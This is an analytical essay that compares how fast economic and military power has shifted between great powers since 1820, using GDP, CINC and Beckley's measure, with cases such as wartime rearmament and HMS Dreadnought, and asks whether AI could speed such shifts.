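# How fast national power has shifted in the past, and how fast AI might shift it

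## Relative power and how its speed is measured

In international politics, a state's strength matters mainly in comparison with that of other states. An army of a million is large beside a neighbour's hundred thousand but small beside five million. Scholars therefore study *relative power*, which is a state's economic and military resources compared with those of other states. A *power shift* is a change over time in the ratio or share of power between states. Among the strongest states, such shifts have usually taken decades, though military balances have sometimes turned within a few years. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) now expect advanced systems to shift power between states within years, or even months. Others think that nuclear weapons, the time it takes to build things and the ease of copying would prevent this. They disagree about how many years it takes for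 power to move from one great power to another, and whether AI would change that.

Nobody can answer without choosing a yardstick first, and the choice of yardstick can move the answer by most of a century.

### Great powers, latent power and mobilised power

A great power is, roughly, a state strong enough to compete with the strongest state over security and influence. In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), the Dartmouth political scientist Jennifer Lind used history to set that threshold, comparing past and present states on common metrics such as GDP and military spending. She found that great powers do not need parity with the leading state to enter a dangerous rivalry with it. By her assessment, China is a superpower on most dimensions, while Russia and India are not great powers. In *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025), she added that China today is more powerful than the Soviet Union was during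 the Cold War.

If she is right, the date of *overtaking* (when a rising state equals and then passes the leading one on a stated measure) is only one of the dates worth knowing. A challenger's rise from one fifth of the leader's strength to two fifths may matter more for war and peace than its final rise to parity.

*Latent power* is the stock of resources a state could turn to war, such as people, factories, money and technical knowledge. *Mobilised power* is the forces it has ready now. The two can change at very different speeds. A government can double its army in two years without economic growth by drawing on resources it already has, and an economy can double while the army stays the same size. So the speed at which power can shift between any two states depends on which kind is measured.

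### GDP, CINC and Beckley's net measure

The usual measure of latent power is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Economists compare GDPs either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which applies one set of prices everywhere, so a haircut in Chengdu counts as much as the same haircut in Chicago. At market rates, StatisticsTimes' *china gdp* (2026), using International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures, gives 2025 GDP of about $19.4 trillion for China and $30.6 trillion for the United States. At PPP, DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* gives $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States.

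Which is better for measuring power depends on what a state wants to buy. PPP suits soldiers' pay, shipyard labour and concrete. Market rates suit whatever a state has to import. AI needs both kinds of thing, since buildings and electricity come mostly at local prices while many chips cross borders. (The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, according to the IMF report covered in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).)

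Political scientists who want industrial and military resources in a single figure often use the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It comes from Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on states and wars, and its founding article is a 1972 paper by J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey. For each state and year the compilers take six quantities, turn each into a share of the world total, and average the shares:

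CINC = (share of total population + share of urban population + share of iron and steel production + share of energy consumption + share of military personnel + share of military expenditure) / 6

A state with a tenth of the world total on every component scores 0.10. The newest release, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022.

Because the six components have equal weight, CINC responds weakly to a large change in just one of them, which is the sort of change AI might bring. If a state with 35 percent of the world's military spending doubled its budget while every other state's stayed the same, its share of spending would jump to 52 percent, but its CINC score would rise by less than 0.03 because the other five components would not have moved. The scores are also sensitive to data errors. Russia's military personnel for 2000 were once mistakenly entered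 as 15,200 instead of 1,004, and when Correlates of War corrected the entry, Russia's score for that year fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The project urges caution in using the raw components to compare one period with another, but anyone measuring the speed of power shifts has to make such comparisons.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks that both GDP and CINC mislead because they are gross measures. A poor country with a huge population uses up much of its output feeding, policing and caring for its people, and can compete abroad only with what is left. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley (2018) therefore proposed counting net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities, which he approximates by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, and a reviewer in ISSF's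 *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains that Beckley treats GDP per head as a proxy for military efficiency.

Beckley's index, GDP times GDP per head, equals GDP squared divided by population, so it grows at twice the rate of GDP, minus the rate of population growth. If two countries' populations are steady, a gap of 5 points in their GDP growth produces a gap of about 10 points in the growth of their index scores. China has roughly 1.4 billion people and the United States roughly 340 million, so China needs an economy about twice the size of the American one to equal the American score.

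The index corrects a real error in gross measures, which make nineteenth-century China look stronger than it was. But it doesn't literally subtract anything, and it can give odd results. A country that lost a third of its people, who together had produced a tenth of its output, would score 21 percent higher afterwards. The index works best as a check on raw GDP.

### From growth rates to years

Let the leader's economy be L and the challenger's C, each growing at a steady rate. The challenger draws level when its faster growth has made up the whole initial ratio between them. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

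Years to overtaking = ln(L / C) / growth gap

The *growth gap* is the difference between the two yearly growth rates. For an economy half the leader's size with a gap of 5 points, ln 2 is 0.693, and 0.693 / 0.05 is 13.9, so about 14 years. (This treats growth as continuous. Compounding once a year, with growth of 7 and 2 percent, gives 14.5.)

Catch-up time depends on the logarithm of the size ratio, so a challenger a quarter of the leader's size needs 28 years at the same growth gap, twice as long as a challenger half the leader's size. Doubling the growth gap halves the catch-up time. For the challenger half the leader's size to catch up in two years rather than 14, the gap would have to be 35 percentage points, and to catch up in one year, 69 points.

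Those numbers are far larger than today's. The IMF's October 2026 forecasts, as reported in dpa-AFX's *IMF Raises Global Growth Outlook Despite Geopolitical Tensions* (2026), put Chinese growth at 4.5 percent in 2026 and 4.0 percent in 2027, against 2.3 percent in both years for the United States. The gap is therefore 2.2 percentage points in 2026 and 1.7 in 2027. For AI to carry an economy from half the leader's size to parity in two years, the gap would have to be sixteen to twenty times as wide.

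The formula also applies when a leader is pulling away. If the leader grows 5 percentage points a year faster than its rival, the ratio between them doubles in the same 14 years.

Growth gaps can change over time, and in many AI scenarios they do. The challenger draws level when the yearly gaps add up to ln(L / C), in whatever order they come. For an economy half the leader's size, that total is about 69 points. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the gap were 1 point in the first year and doubled every year after that. The challenger would draw level early in the seventh year, having covered more than half the distance in roughly the last thirteen months. At the end of year four, it would have covered only 15 of the 69 points. Projecting its average pace up to then would put parity about 14 years away, when it was actually little more than two years away. Historical averages alone therefore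 cannot settle how fast AI might shift power.

For a country's position in the world as a whole, the useful quantity is its share of world output, s. If the country's output is Y and everyone else's is R, then s = Y / (Y + R), and differentiating gives:

Yearly change in share = s(1 − s) × growth gap with the rest of the world

A country with 25 percent of world output and a 3-point growth gap gains 0.25 × 0.75 × 3, or about 0.56 percentage points a year. A given growth gap changes a country's share fastest when the country produces half the world's output, because s(1 − s) is largest there. For wide gaps, the formula gives only the starting pace. Each year, the exact version multiplies the ratio of the country's output to everyone else's by e raised to the growth gap. Under that version, a country with 25 percent of world output would need a gap of about 48 points to gain ten percentage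 points in one year.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how fast shares of world GDP are shifting now. StatisticsTimes (2025) puts the combined Chinese and American share at 34.4 percent at PPP, with about 20 percent for China and 15 percent for the United States. Given the IMF's forecast of 3.1 percent world growth in 2026, China's share would rise by a little under 0.3 percentage points this year and the American share would fall by about 0.1.

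### How the measure changes the date

At market exchange rates, however, China's share of world GDP has fallen recently, from a peak of 18.5 percent in 2021 to 16.6 percent in 2025, according to StatisticsTimes. Yet China's economy grew 5 percent in real terms in 2025, against 3.5 percent for the world, as reported in SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). A country's market-rate share can fall while its relative production rises, because the share also depends on prices and exchange rates. Chinese inflation was zero in 2025 while American prices rose 2.7 percent, and China's output measured in dollars grew only about 3.5 percent.

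The table compares the measures. The future dates come from the overtaking formula and assume that populations and relative prices stay constant. The earlier year assumes a constant growth gap of 2.2 percentage points, and the later year assumes a constant gap of 1.7.

| Measure | Position | When China passes the United States |
|---|---|---|
| CINC | China ahead, 0.199 to 0.142, in 2007 | Between 1996 and 2004, in different published datings |
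| GDP at PPP | China ahead by a third in 2025 | Mid-2010s |
| GDP × GDP per head, at PPP | United States ahead, 2.3 to 1 | About 2044 to 2050 |
| GDP at market rates | United States ahead, 1.6 to 1 | About 2046 to 2052 |
| GDP × GDP per head, at market rates | United States ahead, 10 to 1 | About 2078 to 2093 |

The PPP date is the most certain. Our World in Data's *Data update*, which charts the World Bank's 2026 release, shows the lines crossing around the mid-2010s, and StatisticsTimes gives the year as 2014.

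The later dates are calculations, not forecasts, and they are very sensitive to the growth gap. If the growth gap kept shrinking by half a point a year, as it does between 2026 and 2027, it would disappear by about 2031. China would by then have gained about 6 of the 46 points it needs at market rates, and it would not overtake.

So a claim that power "has shifted" or "will shift within a decade" means little without a stated measure. GDP is probably the best default for measuring speed, because both formulas apply to it directly and it fully reflects changes in output. CINC and Beckley's index are then useful for checking whether a result depends on the choice of GDP.

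### What the numbers miss

None of these measures captures the quality of armed forces. The political scientist Phil Arena criticized CINC for this, in an argument relayed by the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. The index ranks China above the United States in military capability, which few observers of world politics would accept. It gives too much weight to raw materials and does not adjust for how good a military is. Perhaps the ranking is true in the very broad sense that the United States could not conquer China in a total war, but that is not very useful. The omission is serious for measuring speed, because training, software and better weapons can all improve an army without adding soldiers or steel.

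Measures built from national output also leave out alliances unless someone adds them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, includes them in its Asia Power Index. Lowy Institute's *China* (2026) ranks China second with a score of 73.6, closer to the United States than in any year since the index began in 2018, although China's own score fell by 0.1 over the year. It attributes the narrowing to American missteps and identifies China's defence networks, still concentrated on Russia, as its weak point. A measure of output alone would not show the missteps or the thin alliances.

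Geography matters because military force weakens with distance and across water. The Lowy Institute now rates China ahead in deploying force quickly and at scale in the Pacific, but that is little evidence about the balance in the Atlantic. Nuclear weapons may also limit what a country can gain from any economic lead.

CINC also has no component that counts chips, data centres or AI models, and its latest release stops in 2022, just as the current wave of generative AI began. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a nation's total computing power and the number of frontier models it has in the newest generation, in the last three generations and across all generations. It counts models by generation by analogy with air forces, where a small fleet of the latest aircraft can beat a larger fleet several generations older. It also separates what a country controls itself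 from what it rents or imports, because a foreign supplier can cut off access. Clancy and Naugle call these measures notional and have not yet calculated them for any country. Their model also assumes that computing power determines national power in AI, so it cannot be used as evidence for that claim.

A deeper difficulty is that major innovations change the value of what states already own, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains in *National Power After AI*. Railways, for instance, were a windfall for countries rich in the materials for steel. CINC includes iron and steel production because industrialisation had made it central to power, a process that unfolded in waves over decades. If AI changes which resources matter, a fixed index will mismeasure the shift while it is under way, and a faster change will leave less time to work out what a new index should include.

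## How fast economic power has moved between great powers since 1820

Economic power has moved slowly between great powers over the past two centuries. In the fastest cases, Japan after 1950 and China since about 1980, the challenger's economy grew roughly 5 percentage points a year faster than that of the United States for two decades or more, enough to double its relative size about every 14 years. The United States overtook Britain by growing only 2 points a year faster, and Germany gained on Britain by growing less than 1 point faster.

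These rates come mostly from Angus Maddison, a British economist who reconstructed GDP for most of the world back to the year 1. His 2007 estimates use 1990 prices at purchasing power parity and cover a few benchmark years, such as 1820, 1870 and 1913. His successors have extended the work, and the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries up to 2022.

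The nineteenth-century figures are rough. Economic historians estimate income per head from thin evidence and multiply it by an estimate of population. For China, Maddison used $600 a head for 1600, 1700 and 1820, so all of China's economic growth in his series between those dates comes from population growth.

Comparisons between countries also depend on which year's prices are used. Bolt and van Zanden, in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine the biases of three such benchmarks, including 1990 and 2011. The choice matters a lot for China. At Maddison's 1990 prices, China's economy was already 94 percent the size of America's in 2008, but in the World Bank's series it did not catch up until the mid-2010s. Maddison also estimates that China grew 7.7 percent a year from 1989 to 2008, compared with about 10 percent in official figures.

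### The major shifts compared

In the table, the ratio is the first country's GDP divided by the second's, and the last column is the change in the first country's share of world GDP. All rows use Maddison's estimates except the last, which uses rounded IMF figures at PPP.

| Shift | Period | Ratio | Years | Growth gap (points a year) | World share (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | 1820–1870 | 1.02 to 1.39 | 50 | 0.6 | +0.08 |
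| United States and Britain | 1820–1913 | 0.35 to 2.30 | 93 | 2.0 | +0.18 |
| Germany and Britain | 1870–1913 | 0.72 to 1.06 | 43 | 0.9 | +0.05 |
| Soviet Union and United States | 1950–1973 | 0.35 to 0.43 | 23 | 0.9 | −0.01 |
| Soviet Union and United States | 1973–1989 | 0.43 to 0.36 | 16 | −1.1 | −0.11 |
| Japan and United States | 1950–1973 | 0.11 to 0.35 | 23 | 5.0 | +0.21 |
| Japan and United States | 1973–1989 | 0.35 to 0.39 | 16 | 0.6 | +0.03 |
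| China and United States | 1973–1989 | 0.21 to 0.36 | 16 | 3.4 | +0.19 |
| China and United States | 1989–2008 | 0.36 to 0.94 | 19 | 5.1 | +0.51 |
| China and United States (IMF) | 1980–2025 | about 0.11 to 1.34 | 45 | about 5.6 | about +0.4 |

CINC covers almost the same two centuries, but it is an average of six shares, so the difference between two countries' CINC growth rates has no clear economic meaning.

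### Britain, the United States and Germany before 1914

The Industrial Revolution shifted relative power gradually. Between 1820 and 1870, Britain's economy grew only 0.6 percentage points a year faster than France's. Paul Bairoch's ten-yearly estimates of national product suggest that Britain gained fastest on France in the 1850s, when its economy grew 2.4 percent a year and France's grew 1.2 percent. By then Britain had built its main railways and opened its markets to foreign grain, and its exports were booming. French growth was also unusually weak that decade.

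China's shrinking economy caused a bigger shift in world shares during those years. By Maddison's figures, China's share of world output fell from 33 percent in 1820 to 17 percent in 1870, or about 0.3 points a year, faster than any country in the table gained share before 1950. Rebellions in the middle of the century killed tens of millions of Chinese people. The exact numbers are unreliable, but a giant economy in trouble can clearly move world shares faster than a small one that is industrialising.

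The United States gained steadily on Britain. Its economy grew faster than Britain's by 2.1 percentage points a year from 1820 to 1870 and by 2.0 points a year from 1870 to 1913, and drew level in about 1871. Most of this gap came from faster population growth, which accounts for about 1.6 of the 2 points. Between 1820 and 1913, the American population rose from about 10 million to 98 million, while the British population rose from 21 million to 46 million. The United States probably gained fastest before the First World War in the 1870s, when the gap in growth rates reached about 3 points as railways opened the American West to farming and settlement.

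Productivity contributed the rest, but only part of that came from factories. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, labour productivity in industry was already 50 percent higher in America than in Britain in 1870, and by the eve of the First World War American manufacturing workers were twice as productive as British ones. Yet *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes America and Germany overtaking Britain in income per head mainly to a later shift of workers out of agriculture and to developments in services. Both accounts can be right if America had most of its manufacturing lead well before it overtook Britain. A country with very productive factories can still have a modest average income while many of its people work on farms, and that average rises as they leave.

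Germany passed Britain in total output in the first decade of the twentieth century, on both Maddison's and Bairoch's figures. It gained on Britain fastest in the decade from 1900 to 1910, when its economy grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster in Bairoch's data. German growth slowed in that decade, from 3.0 to 2.4 percent a year, but British growth slowed more, from 2.1 to 1.1 percent.

### The Soviet Union, Japan and China

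The Soviet economy probably gained fastest on the American one in the 1930s, when Stalin was forcing industrialisation and the United States was in the Depression. Bairoch estimates that Soviet output grew about 6.5 percent a year between 1925 and 1938, though part of that was recovery, since output in 1925 was well below its 1913 level. The Soviet Union gained little on the United States after 1950, growing 4.7 percent a year until 1973 while the United States grew 3.9 percent. Its share of world output didn't rise, because the rest of the world was growing just as fast.

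The Soviet Union then began to lose ground. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), the Dartmouth political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union could meet the challenges of the mid-twentieth century by using more raw industrial inputs, but that this no longer worked by the end of the century. The ratio fell further after the Soviet state collapsed.

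Japan shows the risk of extrapolating a growth trend. Its fastest decade was the 1960s, when its economy grew about 10 percent a year and the American economy about 4 percent. Japan was rebuilding after the war, saving heavily, buying foreign technology and moving workers from farms to factories. From 1950 to 1973, its annual growth was 5 percentage points higher than America's. If that gap had continued, Japan's economy would have equalled the American one in about 1994. But the gap shrank to 0.6 points after 1973, and Japan's economy was only 39 percent as large as the American one in 1989 and 31 percent in 2008. Because Japan had roughly half as many people as the United States, it would have needed about twice the American income per person to reach parity.

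China has no such limit, which is one reason its rise matters more. Its fastest decade was the 2000s. Brooks and Wohlforth, using US Department of Agriculture data, report that its share of world GDP grew from 4.5 percent in 2000 to 11.3 percent in 2014. Its share therefore rose by about half a percentage point a year, and its economy grew about 7 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and became the place where multinational companies assembled their goods. About half its exports came from firms that imported parts and shipped out finished products, and foreign companies controlled 84 percent of that trade in 2010. So China was borrowing technology and management from abroad on a large scale. The American slump of 2008 and 2009 widened the growth gap further.

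The pace has since dropped. At PPP, China's economy was level with the American one in about 2014 and a third larger in 2025, which implies that it grew about 2.7 percentage points a year faster. At market exchange rates, it rose from 41 percent of the size of the American economy in 2010 to 71 percent in 2020, then fell to 64 percent in 2025.

### Why wide growth gaps close

The leading economy has usually grown slowly, at around 2 to 4 percent a year, because much of its growth has to come from new inventions and discoveries. A follower can grow faster by copying what the leader has invented, moving farm workers into factories, and building the roads and power stations that the leader built long ago. These advantages shrink as the follower uses them up.

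Economists often describe the process with a simple rule:

Gap in growth of income per head = b × ln(leader's income per head / follower's income per head)

Studies of many countries often find a value of b near 0.02. At that value, a country with a tenth of the leader's income gains 4.6 points a year on the leader, a country with a quarter gains 2.8, and a country with half gains 1.4. The follower keeps catching up, but more and more slowly. This is an average, and countries can exceed it for a while. Japan had about a fifth of American income per head in 1950, which implies a gain of 3.2 points a year, but it gained more than 5. China today has about a third, which implies 2.2 points. That is also the gap in total growth that the IMF forecasts for 2026. On this view, China's earlier growth was unusually fast, and its slowdown is a return to a more normal pace.

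Slowdowns can also come suddenly. Barry Eichengreen, Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin found that fast-growing economies typically slow when their income per head reaches 58 percent of the leader's, and that the risk peaks when manufacturing employs 23 percent of workers. Japan had passed the income threshold by 1973. China slowed well before reaching it, so closeness to the leader's income cannot fully explain its slowdown. Brooks and Wohlforth listed other burdens, including an ageing population, pollution and inefficient state companies. They cited forecasts for Chinese growth of 4 to 8 percent a year, with 6 percent typical. The IMF's latest forecasts for China are near the bottom of that range.

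Size also limits growth, because a large country cannot rely on exports as much as a small one can. A country that produces a fifth of world output cannot expand its exports at 10 percent a year for long when its customers' economies are growing at 3 percent.

This explains why followers have not gained on leaders faster, but it does not limit how far a leader could pull ahead if its own research sped up. No leader since 1820 has grown fast enough to test how large that lead could become.

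### From economic to military leadership

The United States had the world's largest industrial economy for decades before it had the strongest armed forces. Its GDP passed Britain's in about 1871. Britain did not accept American equality in battleships until the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the US Army still had fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939. The United States became the clear military leader during the Second World War, about seventy years after its economy overtook Britain's.

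Much of that delay was a choice. The United States had the latent power to arm all along, but it had no strong neighbours and saw little need for a large army. When it entered the First World War, it raised an army of millions in about eighteen months. The American case is therefore better evidence of how long a rich country can choose not to arm than of how long arming takes.

Brooks and Wohlforth think that the delay today comes from inability. Their claim concerns superpower status, meaning the capacity to use force across the whole world, and they give three reasons why China would need decades to reach it even after its economy caught up:

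- China started from a much lower technological level, compared with the leader, than earlier challengers did.
- The American military advantage is larger than the leads that earlier challengers faced.
- Advanced weapons have become harder to make and to use.

Advanced weapons take longer to develop than they used to. Developing an aerospace vehicle took about 5 years in the 1960s and about 10 in the 1990s. Combat aircraft now take 15 to 20 years from research to production, and military satellites about 20. In the 1930s, Germany went in a few years from largely disarmed to able to conquer most of Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that progress this rapid is still possible in some areas, such as missiles. They doubt it is possible for nuclear attack submarines, because they judged that China could build roughly what the United States had built in the 1950s.

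They also distinguish yearly military spending from the stock of equipment and skill it builds. China could raise its budget quickly, but between 2000 and 2014 it spent $1.5 trillion on defence while the United States spent $8.7 trillion, and a few large budgets would not close that gap. A military also has to learn to use its weapons together. Officers need practice, and commanders have to delegate decisions, but China's centralised forces did not encourage delegation. In a shorter essay for *Foreign Affairs*, summarised in Dartmouth's *The Once and Future Superpower (‘Foreign Affairs’)* (2016), they concluded that it has never been so hard for rising powers to climb or to displace leading ones.

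In a reply to a later version of Brooks and Wohlforth's argument, the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, contends that their own preferred indicators point away from a world with a single superpower. Lind found that past challengers entered dangerous rivalries while well short of parity with the leader. If a state can compete with only part of the leader's strength, it matters less that matching the leader would take decades. Brooks and Wohlforth were also measuring global reach, which may matter less in a war over Taiwan, since it would take place next to China.

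Events since 2016 have weakened parts of Brooks and Wohlforth's case. In assessing whether China had the economic resources to challenge the United States, they cautioned that its income per head was 22 percent of the American level at PPP, while the Soviet Union's had been 35 percent in 1960, at the peak of the Cold War. China's is now about a third, close to the Soviet figure. They also proposed judging China's progress by whether it could mass-produce capable jet engines and build quieter nuclear submarines. China's J-20 stealth fighters, which used Russian engines at the time, now fly with Chinese ones. The submarines are harder to judge from outside. Brooks and Wohlforth were probably right that global reach is slow to build, since ten years on China still has no network of overseas bases comparable to the American one. Their general claim that complex weapons take a long time to develop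 also looks sound, but the new engines suggest that they overestimated how long China's technological handicap would last.

### Did Britain's share of world output rise eightfold?

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, states that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. It suggests that a similar increase during the AI transition would give the United States about 70 percent of world output. Its argument depends on the United States passing 50 percent, because it argues that a country above that level could outgrow everyone else combined.

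The eightfold rise is real, but it took four centuries. A footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives the dates as 1500 to 1900 and the shares as 1 percent and 8 percent. Maddison's estimates agree closely:

| Year | Britain's share of world GDP |
|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% |
| 1600 | 1.8% |
| 1700 | 2.9% |
| 1820 | 5.2% |
| 1870 | 9.0% |
| 1913 | 8.2% |

More than half of the proportional rise in Britain's share of world output came before 1820. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840. Over that period Britain's share grew by a factor of about 1.7, from 3.9 percent to 6.5 percent, based on interpolation between Maddison's benchmarks. Even from 1700 to 1870, a generous definition of the Industrial Revolution, the share only tripled.

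Britain's share of world output grew eightfold between 1700 and 1870 only if the 1870 figure includes its empire. Using Maddison's data, Goedele De Keersmaeker estimated that the whole British Empire produced 24 percent of world output in 1870, half of it in India. Britain acquired most of the extra output by conquest, so the increase is not a precedent for how a new technology affects growth.

The correction changes the essay's result. Forethought starts with the United States at 25 percent of world output, a ratio of 1 to 3 with the rest of the world, and multiplies American output by eight to get 8 to 3, or 73 percent. Britain's ratio to the rest of the world grew 3.3 times between 1700 and 1870. Multiplying the American ratio by 3.3 instead gives the United States 53 percent, just above the threshold. Using only 1820 to 1870, when Britain's ratio grew 1.8 times, gives 38 percent.

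The starting point is also a problem. A quarter of world output is roughly the American share at market exchange rates, while Maddison's British figures are at PPP. The American share at PPP is about 15 percent, and multiplying from there by 3.3 gives only 37 percent. (For China, Forethought starts from 20 percent, which is the PPP figure.)

The United States would have been a better precedent. Its share of world output rose more than tenfold, from 1.8 percent in 1820 to 18.9 percent in 1913, although mass immigration and the settlement of a continent accounted for much of the increase. China's share nearly quadrupled between 1973 and 2008. A country would have to outgrow the rest of the world by about 21 percentage points a year to multiply its relative output eightfold in ten years, three times the gap that China achieved between 2000 and 2014.

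## Cases in which military power shifted within a few years

Armed forces can change much faster than the economies that support them. In 1940 the United States produced a quarter as many munitions as Germany by value, and in 1944 two and a half times as many. American munitions production therefore grew about 57 percentage points a year faster than Germany's, more than ten times the gap between China's and America's economic growth rates from 1989 to 2008.

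Most shifts this fast happened because a state mobilised resources it already had, a new weapon made older ones less valuable, or a state collapsed.

### German and American rearmament

A government's military spending is the size of its economy multiplied by the share that goes to the armed forces. Even a fast-growing economy takes years to double, but the share can rise tenfold in a few years if it starts low. According to Tooze's *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?*, the major powers rarely spent more than 3 to 5 percent of GDP on their militaries before 1914, but commonly devoted 30 to 40 percent of output to the First World War. The share has a ceiling, so a state that has made this jump cannot make it again until it demobilises.

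The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's forces, and *Armaments Expenditures 1928-1943*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes the country's military spending in the last years before Hitler as practically nothing. A table in the student journal *Populo Spring 2019* (2019) puts the military's share of German output at 3 percent in 1933, 13 percent in 1936 and 23 percent in 1939. Chambon (2026) cites an estimate that the share rose 22-fold between 1933 and 1938, while the table implies a rise of less than sixfold. The two figures probably differ mainly because of their starting points, since a 22-fold rise to 17 percent means that Germany spent less than 1 percent in 1933. By either estimate, the military's share of output rose by about 15 percentage points in five years.

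It could do this cheaply because so many Germans were out of work. As the economic historian Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, points out, military orders mostly took up slack, and between 1932 and 1938 German output grew by almost three times as much as military spending did. Harrison also reproduces estimates of munitions production by Raymond Goldsmith, who had worked on American war planning. They are in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices:

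| Country | 1935–39 (yearly average) | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Britain | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |

In the late 1930s Germany was producing as many munitions as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. Britain had begun to rearm in 1935, but until March 1938 its government did not let rearmament interfere with normal trade, and it spent only 7 percent of national income on defence that year. In March 1939 it gave up on fighting a limited war without a large army. Defence spending reached 48 percent of national income in 1940, and British munitions production passed Germany's in 1941. Britain therefore took about two years to catch up once it began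 rearming in earnest. France had less time, because Germany defeated it in six weeks in 1940.

Conquest then gave Germany resources that it could not have raised at home. Harrison calculates that by 1943 Germany was spending 76 percent of its national income on the war but financing only 60 percent from its own production. The other 16 percent came from the countries it had occupied. Germany had lost all of these outside resources by 1945.

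The American build-up was larger and faster. By Harrison's figures, the war took 1 to 3 percent of American national income in 1940, 36 to 40 percent in 1942 and about half in 1944. The lower figures exclude supplies for allies. Defence took more than 40 percent of GDP, which is larger than national income, in both 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). The armed forces grew from about half a million people to more than 11 million. American factories made 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944. In 1943 alone they made 29,500 tanks, which *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* notes is more than Germany made in the whole war.

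People often call the American output of the Second World War a miracle, a word that *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of American war production, disputes. Munitions production rose 28-fold after 1940. Gross national product also grew fast, but by only 52 percent between 1939 and 1944. Most of the rise in munitions came from putting idle workers and factories to use and switching others to military goods. The country already had the steelworks, car plants and engineers. Tassava describes converting factories to military production as the key economic issue of 1940 to 1942, and many executives resisted it because they feared losing customers to competitors who kept making civilian goods.

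Some of the capacity was new. Aircraft plants grew from 13 million square feet of floor space before the war to more than 167 million in 1943. But only an industrial country could build factories that quickly, and even the United States needed time to organise itself. By mid-1942 the government had signed war contracts worth more than the national product of 1941, and it took about eighteen months to settle which agency controlled what.

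The Soviet Union also depended on earlier investment, under much worse conditions. During the forced industrialisation of 1928 to 1940, industry, construction and transport grew from 28 to 46 percent of Soviet output, according to Davies and Harrison's *Defence outlays and defence industry in the 1930s*. Planners also spread military orders through civilian factories, so that many could convert quickly. The country drew on this earlier investment to mobilise in months when Germany invaded in 1941. Munitions production rose by a third the next year, even though Germany had overrun much of Soviet industry.

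### HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* is the classic example of a weapon that made existing fleets obsolete. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. According to *HMS Dreadnought*, the Portsmouth dockyard laid it down on 2 October 1905, ran its engine trials on 3 October 1906, and had it ready for service that December.

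Britain had the largest number of older battleships, so it had the most to lose from HMS Dreadnought. Ross (2004) argues in *Dreadnought* that the ship erased existing leads in the naval race, and that the British accepted this because they expected to build faster than the Germans. The counts below use the completion dates in *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914* to track what happened next. They include battlecruisers, which were faster ships with similar guns and thinner armour. The counts are approximate because the list sometimes puts a whole class of ships under the year the first one was completed.

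| End of year | Britain | Germany | Germany as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1909 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 1911 | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| 1912 | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| August 1914, with ships nearing completion | 34 | 24 | 71% |

Britain was the only country with these ships for about three years. The United States and Japan completed their first in 1910, Austria-Hungary in 1912, France and Italy in 1913, and Russia in 1914. Not all of these countries were copying Britain, since Congress had authorised the first American ships of this kind before Britain laid down *Dreadnought*.

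Germany gained the most from the reset. Ross reports that *Jane's Fighting Ships* ranked it fifth among naval powers in 1906, and by 1914 it was second. Its navy laws provided for three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908, and by the end of 1911 Germany had almost caught up in finished ships. Britain responded to the German programme in 1909 with a burst of orders for ships that entered service from 1911.

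*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) gives 45 British ships and 26 German ones at the start of the war, including those still under construction. Germany thus had 58 percent as many ships as Britain, short of the two-thirds it had planned for. Bönker thinks Britain had won almost as soon as the race began, because it could raise taxes to pay for more ships and the German government struggled to. *Dreadnought* made the old fleets less valuable, but Britain still had its shipyards and tax base, and used them to restore much of its lead within a few years.

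### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (dates from Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*). Its monopoly gave it limited military power for most of those four years, because it had few bombs and little ability to deliver them.

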